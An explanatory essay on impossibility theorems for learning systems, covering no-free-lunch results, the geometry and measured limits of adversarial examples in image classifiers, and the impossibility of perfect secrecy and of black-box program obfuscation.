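# When a desired property of a learning system is provably impossible, and what designers can do then

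## What an impossibility proof establishes

An impossibility proof is a mathematical argument that no system of a stated kind can have a stated property under stated assumptions. The oldest well-known cases come from geometry. For more than two thousand years people tried to trisect an arbitrary angle with a compass and an unmarked straightedge, and in the nineteenth century mathematicians proved that this is impossible. In the twentieth century, logicians proved that computation has limits too. Alan Turing, for example, proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. Researchers in machine learning and security have since proved similar results about properties that designers of learning systems want, such as privacy, fairness and resistance to attack.

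It is easy to read more into an impossibility proof than it establishes. A nineteenth-century theorem shows that some angles cannot be trisected with a compass and an unmarked straightedge, but any angle can be trisected if the straightedge has two marks on it. Similarly, what the designer of a learning system can still do depends on the exact wording of the theorem.

### Learners, attackers and the worst case

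*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses the example of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty before anyone tries it. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not. An input is one combination of these three features, and its label is "tasty" or "not tasty". A learner is a procedure that takes some labelled bowls, the training data, and returns a rule for labelling every bowl, including those with combinations absent from the training data.

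The hypothesis class is the set of rules from which the learner may choose. According to the standard theory, as summarised in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026), a learner with a small class will probably do about as well on new data as on its training data, but it does badly on both if the class contains no good rule. A learner with a large class can fit the training data closely and still fail on new data, which statisticians call overfitting.

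The training distribution describes how often each kind of example appears while the system learns, and the test distribution describes how often each kind appears later, in use. Most guarantees in learning theory assume that the two are the same. That assumption can fail without anyone intending it, as when a system learns from a kitchen's hot oatmeal and the kitchen starts serving it cold in summer.

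Security research also considers people who intend harm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A statement of all three is called an attacker model. The goal may be to disrupt a service, force wrong outputs or extract private information. Capabilities range from sending queries to corrupting the training data, and knowledge ranges from little or none ("black-box") to complete ("white-box"). Adversarial examples will come up repeatedly. These are inputs that the attacker has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the system mislabels them.

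Impossibility proofs very often concern worst-case guarantees, since a single bad case is enough to refute one. A worst-case guarantee must hold for every input, data distribution or attacker that the definition allows, while a typical-case guarantee need only hold on average or with high probability. The difference matters when someone is attacking the system. Suppose a system mislabels one input in a thousand. Users who send inputs at random meet an error rate of 0.1%, but an attacker who finds a mislabeled input can submit it every time and get an error every time.

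### The parts of a theorem

The clearest account of what goes into an impossibility theorem comes from outside machine learning. *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* (Lynch, 1989) collects results about separate processes that have to coordinate. It begins with Armin Cremers and Tom Hibbard, who in 1976 were studying two processes that share one memory variable and one resource, such as a printer. Only one process may use the printer at a time, the system must keep making progress, and access must be fair. Cremers and Hibbard found a solution in which the variable can hold three different values, and they proved that two are not enough.

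With only two values available, there must be two situations that require opposite behaviour from A even though the variable holds the same value and A is in the same state. In one, B is using the printer and A must wait, while in the other, B does not need it and A must go ahead. A cannot distinguish the two situations, so it does the same thing in both and breaks one of the requirements.

To prove even this much, Cremers and Hibbard had to write down what earlier work on such algorithms had left vague. The result was a theorem with three movable parts, and impossibility theorems about learning systems have the same three:

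- The definition is the exact statement of the property. Here it combines exclusive use, progress and fairness. Without the fairness requirement, two values are plenty.
- The class of systems is the range of designs that the proof covers, here those with a single two-valued variable that a process can read and update in one step. A third value removes the problem. If processes can only read or write in separate steps, no number of values in a single variable is enough.
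- The assumptions about the world cover everything the designer does not control. Here, a process that has begun its protocol keeps taking steps, and a process that gets the printer gives it back. If processes could stop anywhere, no system could promise progress.

All of these are premises, and the theorem establishes only that they cannot all hold together. Write D for the definition, C for the class of systems and A for the situations that the assumptions permit. A typical worst-case result then has this form:

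∀S ∈ C, ∃w ∈ A: system S violates D in situation w.

Because of the order of the two quantifiers, each system has a bad situation, but a different system may handle that situation well. The formula does not indicate which of D, C and A a designer should give up.

### The no-free-lunch theorem in numbers

The best-known impossibility results about learning are the no-free-lunch theorems, and the oatmeal example is small enough to work through one by hand. Three yes/no features give 2³ = 8 possible bowls. A complete rule assigns one of two labels to each bowl, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If the learner receives the correct labels for five bowls, three labels remain unknown, so 2³ = 8 of the 256 rules fit the data.

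Suppose the learner predicts "tasty, not, not" for the three unseen bowls. The table compares that prediction with each of the eight rules that could still be true.

| True labels of the three unseen bowls | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| tasty, tasty, tasty | 1 |
| tasty, tasty, not | 2 |
| tasty, not, tasty | 2 |
| tasty, not, not | 3 |
| not, tasty, tasty | 0 |
| not, tasty, not | 1 |
| not, not, tasty | 1 |
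| not, not, not | 2 |

The right-hand column adds up to 12, an average of 1.5 correct predictions out of 3, the same as tossing a coin would average. Every other prediction produces the same tally, however the learner used the five labels: three right under one rule, two right under three rules, one right under three and none right under one. Ebtekar and colleagues show that, in general, with n inputs, k possible labels and m labelled inputs, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions remain, and exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them assign any given label to any given unseen input. In the example those numbers are eight and four, so each unseen bowl is tasty under half of the remaining rules.

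David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published theorems of this type in the 1990s, and Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that, if this conclusion is taken at face value, cross-validation (choosing the method that does best on held-out data) is no more justified than choosing the method that does worst.

Nobody disputes the counting, but the averaging is open to dispute because a plain mean over the eight rules treats them as equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald identify this uniform distribution as the premise on which Wolpert's conclusion depends, and they agree with earlier critics that it amounts to assuming a universe where learning is impossible.

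The result is very different if we assume instead that tastiness depends on at most one feature. Only eight rules are then possible: always tasty, never tasty, and two for each feature, such as "tasty if hot" and "tasty if cold". Any two of these rules agree on at most four of the eight bowls, so five labelled bowls always identify the true rule, and the learner labels all three unseen bowls correctly. The average number of correct labels rises from 1.5 to 3 with no extra data. But the guarantee holds only if the true rule is one of these 8 out of the 256 conceivable rules.

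So the practical question is whether real problems look like uniform draws. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that they do not. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Uniformly random data almost never have a short description. Fewer than one string of bits in 500,000 has a description even 20 bits shorter than itself. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of two standard image collections and of most of the tabular datasets they tried. For the image collections, the compression let them reject, with extremely high confidence, the hypothesis that the labels came from a uniform draw. They also rearranged tabular data, such as data on airline delays, into the form of images and trained image-recognition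 networks on them. The networks generalised well, although the data lacked the spatial structure that such networks are designed to use. This suggests that quite different problems share some structure.

Ebtekar and colleagues reply that experience of past problems cannot by itself justify an expectation about the next one. If each past problem counts as one data point, the same arithmetic applies to the sequence of problems, and every possible next problem is consistent with the record. They add that what counts as "simple" depends on the language the programs are written in. These are good objections to anyone who claims to have proved, without assumptions, that learning must succeed. But they don't undermine the evidence that the labels people actually collect are far from uniform, and for an engineer that evidence is enough to set the averaged theorem aside. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note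 that Wolpert himself never claimed that algorithms perform equally well in practice.

Another version of the theorem involves no averaging over problems, and the appeal to structure does not refute it. For every learner that works from data alone, there is a task on which it does badly and some other learner does well. In Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David's textbook version, a learner that receives at most half of the possible inputs has an expected error of at least a quarter on its bad task. This worst-case result establishes only that no learner is universal. It does not establish that some task defeats every learner, or that a particular learner will ever meet its bad task. The negative results about language models in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) rest on this worst-case version, and the paper's title illustrates how a worst-case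 impossibility can coexist with a reassuring typical case. Such theorems also do not require evenly spread inputs. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) gives a version for uneven inputs, along with a sufficient amount of training data, which grows with how spread out the inputs are and can be much smaller than the number of possible inputs.

### Kinds of proof, and how firmly they stand

No-free-lunch arguments are one family among several. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, sort several dozen results by the mechanism that produces the impossibility:

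- Deduction: formal reasoning cannot settle every question about sufficiently complex systems. Rice's theorem, for instance, rules out a general test for any non-trivial property of what programs do.
- Indistinguishability: different underlying states produce identical observations, so no amount of data can separate them.
- Induction: finite data are compatible with many hypotheses, as in the oatmeal example.
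- Trade-offs: several desirable properties conflict, as some definitions of fairness do.
- Intractability: a solution exists in principle, but finding it takes more time or memory than anyone has.

The mechanism behind an impossibility proof suggests which remedies might work. More data of the same kind will not help with an indistinguishability result, though a new sensor might. Faster hardware can make larger problems feasible despite an intractability result, but it does not help when the impossibility is deductive.

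Some impossibility results are unconditional, meaning that they follow from accepted mathematics alone, such as the count of oatmeal rules. Others are conditional, meaning that they hold only if some unproven assumption does. Many results in cryptography assume that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers generally believe that such functions exist, but nobody has proved it. Many intractability results assume that P ≠ NP, which roughly means that some problems are hard to solve even though a proposed solution is easy to check. Conditional results are still worth taking seriously. If one-way functions did not exist, much of the world's encryption would also fail, so relying on their absence is a poor plan.

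Some well-known "impossibilities" have weaker standing than either. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, and Brcic and Yampolskiy list it as unproven. They give the same status to the claim that some decisions of intelligent systems have no explanation that is both accurate and comprehensible, because the argument for it equates an explanation with a formal proof. They qualify their entry for the uncontrollability of AI with the phrase "under degenerate conditions". They conclude that some of the theorems they collected are too specific, or rest on implicit assumptions that limit their use.

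A long record of failed attempts is yet another kind of evidence. Lynch writes that she and her colleagues came to believe that n processes could not share a resource fairly unless the shared variable had about n possible values. They had proved, under a technical assumption, that at least n/2 values were necessary, and they tried to raise that bound to n. Every attempt failed, but the reasons for the failures suggested how a working algorithm would have to look, and the one they built used only about n/2 values.

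Machine-learning security consists largely of such records of failure. NIST observes that the widely used learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, that developers mostly adopt defences because they seem to work, and that results limiting common defences have only begun to appear. If attackers have broken twenty successive defences, a designer has good reason to expect the twenty-first to fail, which may be reason enough not to release the system. But she can't tell from those failures which premise to change, because a record of failures, unlike a proof, doesn't come with a list of premises.

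### Three responses

Lynch remarked that most developers who learn that their goal is provably impossible keep trying anyway. She attributed this to their goals being flexible rather than to stubbornness. Developers who cannot guarantee a property absolutely may settle for achieving it with sufficiently high probability, and because of the theorem, they must then state more exactly what the system accomplishes.

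Lynch's example is a case of changing the definition. The designer gives up the exact mathematical statement and looks for another that still serves the purpose. Cryptographers did this with obfuscation, which scrambles a program to hide its workings, by adopting a weaker guarantee of secrecy. However, the new definition may be achievable only because it no longer protects anyone.

Changing the solution means keeping the property but building a kind of system that the theorem does not cover. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer the no-free-lunch theorems in this way. The theorems concern learners that take only data as input, whereas many standard methods also take a hypothesis class. It is reasonable to ask only that such a method perform as well as possible relative to the class it receives. In the oatmeal example, somebody has to supply the eight one-feature rules. The risk now lies in choosing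 those rules, because the guarantee is of little use if they are the wrong ones.

A designer who accepts the limit keeps every premise of the theorem but stops requiring that the property always hold. Knowing that the system will sometimes fail, she designs around the failures, restricts what the system may do, or does not deploy it.

This list does not include giving up the assumptions about the world, because a designer can rarely choose them. She cannot make data simple or attackers ignorant, so she can only find out whether an assumption holds in her case. If it does not, the theorem does not apply to her system, though the property may still be unachievable for some other reason.

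## Checking whether the theorem applies: are adversarial examples inevitable?

All three responses have drawbacks, and the designer would accept them needlessly if the theorem didn't apply to her system. Her first step is therefore to check whether her system satisfies each of the theorem's premises.

In 2018 several groups published proofs that seemed to show that no image classifier can avoid adversarial examples, and other researchers have since compared the proofs' premises with real images. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) recount how attackers had broken one defence after another, including a group of defences from a single conference that year, and ask whether these failures had a common cause.

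### The argument from geometry

A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Suppose for simplicity that all pictures lie on the surface of a sphere of radius 1. A classifier divides this surface into regions, one for each label. At least one label, say "cat", covers no more than half of the surface, so the "not a cat" region covers at least half. The attacker starts from a picture of a cat and tries to reach the "not a cat" region by moving at most ε along the surface.

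The attacker's chances depend on how much of the sphere lies within ε of that region. The region's exact shape turns out not to matter, because of an old theorem by Paul Lévy: among regions that cover half the sphere, none has less surface close to it than a hemisphere. For a hemisphere, Shafahi and colleagues give this bound:

share of the surface farther than ε away ≤ √(π/8) · e^(−(n−1)ε²/2)

Here n is the number of dimensions, and √(π/8) is about 0.627. With n = 784 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is −3.915 and the share is at most 0.627 × 0.0199, or about 1.3%, so nearly every cat is within reach. With n = 10, the same formula gives 0.627 × 0.956, or about 60%. This bound is uninformative because the hemisphere contains half of the surface, so at most half can lie outside.

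The number of dimensions matters because the squares of a point's n coordinates must add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size. A point's height above the equator is one of these coordinates. It is typically about 0.036 in 784 dimensions and about 0.32 in 10, so a step of 0.1 takes almost any point across the equator in 784 dimensions but not in 10.

To get from the sphere to a class of pictures, Shafahi and colleagues multiply the bound by V, the highest density that the class reaches anywhere, relative to an even spread over the sphere. A random picture from the class is then either already misclassified or within ε of a misclassified point, with probability at least

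1 − V · √(π/8) · e^(−(n−1)ε²/2).

If the cats cover the sphere evenly, V is 1 and the probability is almost 99%. The argument doesn't depend on the classifier being a neural network, so changing the architecture or training method can't help while the premises hold.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) applied the same geometry to an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, often cited as "Adversarial Spheres". Their data lie on two spheres with a common centre, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere a point came from. They proved that, for any fixed error rate, the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most on the order of 1/√n in n dimensions. If a classifier mislabels 1% of the inner sphere in 500 dimensions, that average distance is at most about 0.1,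 wherever the errors are. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) extends the result to a wider family of distributions, including bell curves in many dimensions. Despite its title, it relies on geometry, not on counting possible rules.

### The premises, one at a time

The theorem about two spheres covers only classifiers that make some errors. A perfect classifier exists for that task, since it only has to measure the distance from the centre. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simple network, whose units square their inputs, that became perfect when given unlimited training examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) reports a near-perfect classifier from a modest amount of data. Its method links points that lie close together, so that points on the inner sphere form one large cluster and points on the outer sphere stay isolated. The premise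 that the classifier makes some errors does hold for photographs, because every image classifier in use makes mistakes.

Shafahi and colleagues assume that the classifier labels every possible input, but not that it makes errors on ordinary pictures. A classifier allowed to answer "I don't know" can leave most of the input space unlabelled, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. An attacker can still disrupt it by altering pictures so that it declines to label them.

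The theorem also depends on how the size of a change is measured. Real pictures have pixel values between 0 and 1, so they lie in a cube and not on a sphere, and Shafahi and colleagues prove a second theorem for that case. Its guarantee is reasonably strong when the attacker is limited by the total length of the change. Most research instead limits how far any single pixel may move, and Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak under that measure. They also show that the bound can't be improved much in general, because some regions of the cube nearly match it.

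Under the proof's definition, a changed picture is an adversarial example whenever the classifier's label differs from the original class. This assumes that a small change never turns a picture of a cat into one of something else. The assumption seems obvious for imperceptible changes, but it needs checking for the changes that researchers actually permit.

### Do pictures fill the space?

The remaining premise is that the pictures in a class are spread out, and the guarantee is very sensitive to it. On the 784-dimensional sphere with ε = 0.1, the guarantee falls to zero once V reaches about 80, meaning the class at its densest point is about 80 times as dense as an even spread.

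The cube is less forgiving still. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) puts the second theorem into a form that makes this easy to see. Let γ be the average squared change per pixel value, and suppose that the class evenly fills a box of volume e^(−nλ) inside the cube. A random picture is then misclassified, or has an adversarial example, with probability at least

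1 − e^(−n(πγ − λ)) / (2π√(nγ)).

Roughly, the formula is informative only if πγ is larger than λ. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers per picture, and researchers usually let the attacker change each number by at most 8/255. That makes γ at most about 0.001 and πγ about 0.003. A class that fills 99% of the cube's width in every direction has a λ of −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, which is already too large for the formula to guarantee anything. Real photographs leave far more of the cube empty than that, if only because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours.

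Shafahi and colleagues considered this exception and answered that an attacker could first add random noise to the pictures, which gives even a very thin set some volume. But if the noise is small, that volume is still tiny, so the density is enormous. They also showed that a large number of dimensions is not enough to make a task fragile. In a thought experiment, they enlarged pictures from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Doubling the width and height quadruples the number of dimensions, but the length of the smallest change that defeats every possible classifier only doubles, as does the length of the picture itself. CIFAR-10 and the doubled MNIST have almost the same number of dimensions, but classifiers for CIFAR-10 were much easier to fool, which they attribute at least partly to its more varied pictures. They conclude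 that the question in their title is "ill-posed" because the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of change.

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have nearly all its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. The converse fails, because two classes could occupy the same small region. But if most of each class lies in its own region and the regions are far enough apart, a robust classifier must exist. It labels every point within ε of a region with that region's class.

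In the paper's counterexample to the spherical theorem, one class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point P, with distances from P spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the other class covers the rest of the sphere. In high dimensions, so little of the sphere's surface is close to P that the density of the first class grows without limit near P. This makes V infinite, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A flat cut through the sphere at distance 0.1 from P separates the classes. An attacker who can move points by 0.01 can get about a tenth of the first class misclassified, and almost none of the second.

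Pal and colleagues call such data "concentrated". This is easily confused with "concentration of measure", the geometric fact behind the impossibility proofs, which hurts robustness. The earlier theorems still hold for data that are spread out. Pal and colleagues' result also does not provide a general method for finding the robust classifier, which could exist and still be too hard to compute.

Real photographs seem to occupy very little of the space. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, found that pictures of one CIFAR-10 class vary substantially in only about 10 directions. They then sampled inputs that an ordinary network confidently assigns to the class, by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network's confidence reached at least 90%. Those inputs varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible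 directions. If a network's "cat" region extends almost everywhere, a picture of a dog is never far from it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions, although even the best had far more than the photographs do. This is a correlation, and the paper derives the link only for a simplified model. Still, it suggests that adversarial examples arise from the regions that networks learn rather than from the spread of the photographs.

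### Measuring the limit on real data

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) also estimates the geometric limit directly. A classifier with 5% error, for example, has an error region that contains 5% of the data, and an attacker succeeds on every picture within ε of that region. The most robust classifier with that error rate is therefore the one whose error region has the fewest pictures within ε.

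Searching every region is impossible, so they searched a manageable family of regions. They grouped the most densely packed training pictures into clusters, covered the clusters with high-dimensional boxes, and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. They chose the number of boxes that did best on test pictures. They also proved that, with enough boxes and enough data, the best region in this family approaches the true optimum.

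They compared the regions with a network that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples (adversarial training). The table gives their main results for the usual limits on the change to each pixel, 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The last row adds a later network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

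| Data | Classifier or error region | Ordinary error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Madry's network | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| MNIST | Region found by search | 1.35% | 8.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | Madry's network | 12.70% | 52.96% |
| CIFAR-10 | Region with similar ordinary error | 14.22% | 29.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | Region with lower ordinary error | 5.94% | 18.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson's network | 6.32% | 26.29% |

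The network was already close to the estimated limit on MNIST but 24 percentage points away on CIFAR-10. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that geometry could not explain the CIFAR-10 gap. Either better classifiers were possible, or something other than geometry prevented them. Gilmer and colleagues had found a similar gap on MNIST with a different measure. They constructed an error region that contained 1% of the data and was an average distance of 6.59 from the data points. For an ordinary network with 0.7% error, the average distance was only 1.3.

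The later network supports the optimistic reading. Its error under attack is half that of Madry's and about 8 percentage points above that of the region with comparable ordinary error. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different attacks. The region's 18% is also not a proven minimum, since the search may have missed a better region. However, Mahloujifar and colleagues did not show that any learning algorithm could produce a classifier that errs on exactly the points in the region they found.

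### What people see in the altered pictures

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how much further the same methods could go by training many networks of different sizes on different amounts of artificial data and fitting curves to the results. Their best network labelled 73.71% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The previous record was 71.07%. The curves level off at about 90%, even with unlimited data and computing power. They estimated that reaching human performance would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 high-end processors.

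Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, then tried to label the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled the network. The team judged 727 of them invalid because too few of the four labellers recognised the original object. In 39% of those 727, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The alterations had in effect made these into pictures of different objects, while staying within a limit that the field had chosen because changes that small were supposed to be harmless. If people are right about all the pictures that the network got right, their average score on the full set is 90.46%.

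This score is close to the level at which the fitted curves flatten, but the agreement may be partly luck. There were only three human raters, they worked on the project, and the attacks targeted the network rather than the raters, so the score does not measure how well people resist attack. The finding about the definition is more secure. The raters were on average 25 points more accurate on the original versions of the same pictures, so the changes had clearly damaged the pictures. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's score to 79.49%.

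So a designer should not want 100% under the usual definition, because it counts a classifier as wrong for calling a picture a frog after the attacker has turned it into a frog. Mahloujifar and colleagues avoided this problem in theory by comparing the classifier's answer with the true label of the altered picture. Their definition is better but hard to test, since somebody has to determine the true label after every attack. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing invalid pictures from the benchmark and designing attacks that leave the object recognisable.

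Adversarial examples remain a substantial practical problem. The 73.71% score dates from 2024, and in March 2026 Salvatore and colleagues still described neural networks as "nowhere near as robust as human vision". Any such score is an upper estimate of robustness, because it reflects only the attacks that the testers ran.

### Who can change the rules

Some machine-learning researchers conclude from cases like this one that theoretical bounds are weak, because practitioners can change the conditions a bound assumes by collecting other data or writing a different program. The classic example is the perceptron, an early single-layer neural network, which cannot determine whether exactly one of two inputs is switched on. Adding a second layer solves the problem, as does keeping the single layer and adding a third input computed from the other two.

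The opposing view is that worst-case results matter whenever an attacker chooses the input. The two-sphere experiment supports this view, because an attack easily found errors that random testing missed. Gilmer and colleagues tested one of their networks on 20 million random points and observed no errors. An attack that searched along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Outside benchmarks, attackers also don't have to keep each pixel within 8/255 of its original value.

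Each side is right about different premises, and it helps to ask who controls each one. The designer controls the kind of system she builds and often the exact definition of success, so if a proof depends on those, changing them is a good answer to it. The attacker controls the input, within whatever access the system gives him, so good average performance doesn't answer a proof about the inputs he can choose. Neither controls how photographs are distributed. An attacker may choose the worst picture near a given photograph, but he cannot make photographs fill a 3,072-dimensional cube. A designer can therefore take him seriously and still conclude that the geometric proof doesn't apply to her data.

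How much the worst case matters depends on how the network is used. Someone who sorts holiday photographs by subject faces no opponent, so the relevant error rate is the ordinary one, about 6%. A website that uses the same network to block forbidden pictures has users who can alter an upload until it passes. For the website, the relevant error rate is at least 26%, even though the impossibility proof doesn't apply here.

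## Changing the definition to a weaker guarantee: secrecy and obfuscation

The geometric proofs about adversarial examples turned out not to cover real photographs. Cryptographers have faced impossibility proofs without this gap, and in two important cases they responded by changing the definition. The new definition of secure encryption works so well in practice that few users know it was changed. For program obfuscation, researchers took about two decades to meet the new definition under established assumptions, and nobody can yet do so with a reasonable amount of computation.

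### Perfect secrecy and semantic security

A sender encrypts a message with a secret key, and the receiver recovers it with the same key. The attacker sees only the encrypted message, called the ciphertext. In the 1940s Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defined perfect secrecy to mean that the ciphertext does not change the attacker's beliefs about the message at all. For every message m and every ciphertext c that can occur,

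P(message = m | ciphertext = c) = P(message = m).

Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as there are possible messages, because each key decrypts a given ciphertext to only one message. Suppose any two-bit message is possible and the key has one bit. An attacker who tries both keys on the ciphertext gets at most two candidates, so he can rule out at least two of the four messages. In general, n-bit messages need n-bit keys. A 1-gigabyte file needs a 1-gigabyte key, and the next file needs a new one.

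The one-time pad achieves this minimum. It flips the bits of the message wherever a random key of the same length has a 1. But the sender and receiver must first exchange a one-gigabyte key in secret, and if they can do that, they could often have exchanged the file itself the same way.

Shannon's definition covers attackers with unlimited computing power, who can try every key. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed semantic security, which covers only efficient attackers, those whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the key. Whatever such an attacker can work out about the message from the ciphertext, he must be able to work out almost as well without it. The difference in his chance of success must be negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as the key gets longer.

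Under this definition, a 256-bit key is enough for the gigabyte file. A pseudorandom generator stretches the key into a gigabyte of bits that no efficient attacker can distinguish from random ones, and the sender uses those bits as a one-time pad. An attacker who could learn something about the file could also distinguish the stretched bits from random ones. Trying every key is infeasible because there are about 10⁷⁷ of them. A machine testing a billion billion keys per second since the Big Bang would have covered less than one part in 10⁴¹.

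Shannon's theorem still holds, so Goldwasser and Micali had to give up secrecy against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Only one key is likely to turn the ciphertext into a sensible file, so the ciphertext contains nearly all the information about the file. The file stays secret only because extracting that information takes too much work. Nobody has proved that it must, so the guarantee depends on the existence of one-way functions. An attacker can also store a ciphertext today and read it in thirty years if somebody finds a faster algorithm, whereas a one-time pad never becomes easier to break.

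These losses are small for most purposes, because the new definition excludes only attackers who, as far as anyone knows, don't exist. A user who can't accept the remaining risk can still exchange long keys.

### Programs as black boxes

Obfuscation is harder because the recipient has to be able to run the program. Barak (2016), in *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*, gives the example of someone going on vacation who wants a colleague to read her encrypted email about one project and no other messages. She writes a program that contains her secret key, decrypts a message, and displays it only if it concerns the project. If she hands over the program as it is, the colleague can read the key. An obfuscator would turn it into a program that behaves identically but does not reveal the key.

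In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman similarly suggested that one might obtain public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt but only one person can decrypt, by scrambling an ordinary encryption program with its key inside and publishing the result. Software companies have long scrambled their programs without proof of security, and attackers have broken many of these schemes, including the one that protected DVDs.

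Some leakage is unavoidable. If a program prints its author's credit card number when the input is 0, then every equivalent program does so as well. If the number appears only in a comment, an obfuscator should remove it. The natural requirement is therefore that the code reveals nothing beyond what people can learn by running the program. The exact version, called virtual black-box security, comes from *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* by Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), which first appeared in 2001. The obfuscator O must turn each program P into a program O(P) that computes the same function and is at most polynomially larger and slower. In addition, for every efficient attacker A there must be an efficient simulator S such that

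|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[Sᴾ = 1]| is negligible in the size of P.

Here A reads the obfuscated code and answers a yes-or-no question about the program, with 1 for yes. The simulator S is meant to answer the same way without the code. It receives only the program's size, but it can choose inputs for P and observe the outputs, as the superscript indicates. If every attacker has such a simulator, having the code gives no attacker an advantage.

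Barak and colleagues restricted the attacker A to one-bit answers because an impossibility proof is stronger when it refutes a weaker definition. If A could give longer answers, impossibility would follow almost immediately, because A could output the obfuscated program itself, and no simulator can write a working copy of a program whose function is too complicated to learn from queries.

### The impossibility proof

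The proof uses two secret strings, α and β, each of k random bits. A program C returns β if its input is α and returns k zeros otherwise. Another program, D, takes a program as input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

Anyone who has the code of both programs can run D with C as its input. D returns 1 however thoroughly the two programs have been obfuscated, because they still compute the same functions. If the input is instead a program Z that returns zeros for every input, D returns 0, unless β is all zeros. An attacker can therefore tell C from Z almost with certainty, without knowing α or β or understanding any of the code.

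A simulator can't do this. To notice any difference between C and Z, it has to submit α, which it can only guess. Queries to D don't help, because D returns 0 unless the simulator submits a program that returns β on input α. With k = 128, a simulator that makes a trillion queries has about a 3 in 10²⁷ chance of getting a nonzero output. Code is a short description of a function that can be given to another program as input, and query access provides no such description.

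So far the proof requires the attacker to hold two programs, C and D. Barak and colleagues extended it to a single program by combining C and D with a switch. The combined program behaves like C if the first input bit is 0 and like D if it is 1. The attacker makes two copies, sets the switch differently in each, and gives one copy to the other as input.

This is enough for programs that accept inputs of any length. A circuit, however, has a fixed input length, and the copy that behaves like C is too long for the other copy to take as input. Barak and colleagues therefore redesigned D so that the attacker can feed C to it piece by piece:

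1. D supplies the bits of α in encrypted form.
2. D also performs single logical operations on encrypted bits and returns the result in encrypted form. The attacker follows the wiring of C gate by gate, asking D to perform each operation, until he has an encryption of C's output, which is β.
3. He submits this to D, which returns α itself whenever it receives an encryption of β. He can then run C on α and see that the output isn't zero.

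A simulator has no wiring to follow, so all it gets from D is encrypted bits that it can't read.

The encryption inside D requires one-way functions, so the result is conditional. Barak and colleagues removed this condition for efficient obfuscators. The proof applies if one-way functions exist, and if they don't, an efficient obfuscator can't exist either, because it would provide a one-way function. It would be easy to obfuscate a program that returns a secret bit on a secret input, but hard to recover the bit from the obfuscated program.

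### Why small adjustments do not help

Barak and colleagues ruled out several slightly weaker definitions of obfuscation. Giving the obfuscator unlimited running time doesn't help if one-way functions exist. Requiring it to hide less doesn't help either. They constructed a family of programs whose complete source code an attacker can reconstruct from any equivalent program, although someone who can only query the programs cannot predict even one particular bit of that code noticeably better than by guessing.

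They also considered obfuscated programs that may make mistakes, provided that each input yields the right output with high probability. Such a program might escape the attack by erring on exactly the queries that the attack makes, so they modified the attack to re-randomise each encrypted bit before using it. A query then depends on C only through the two hidden bits and the logical operation, for which there are 2 × 2 × 16 = 64 possibilities. However the obfuscator places its errors, it can raise the chance of a wrong answer to such a query by at most a factor of 64, so the attack still works if errors are rare enough.

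Restricting the obfuscator to simple programs doesn't help. If factoring large numbers is hard, the counterexample can be implemented by constant-depth circuits of threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. A class of programs too weak to contain the counterexample would also exclude much of cryptography.

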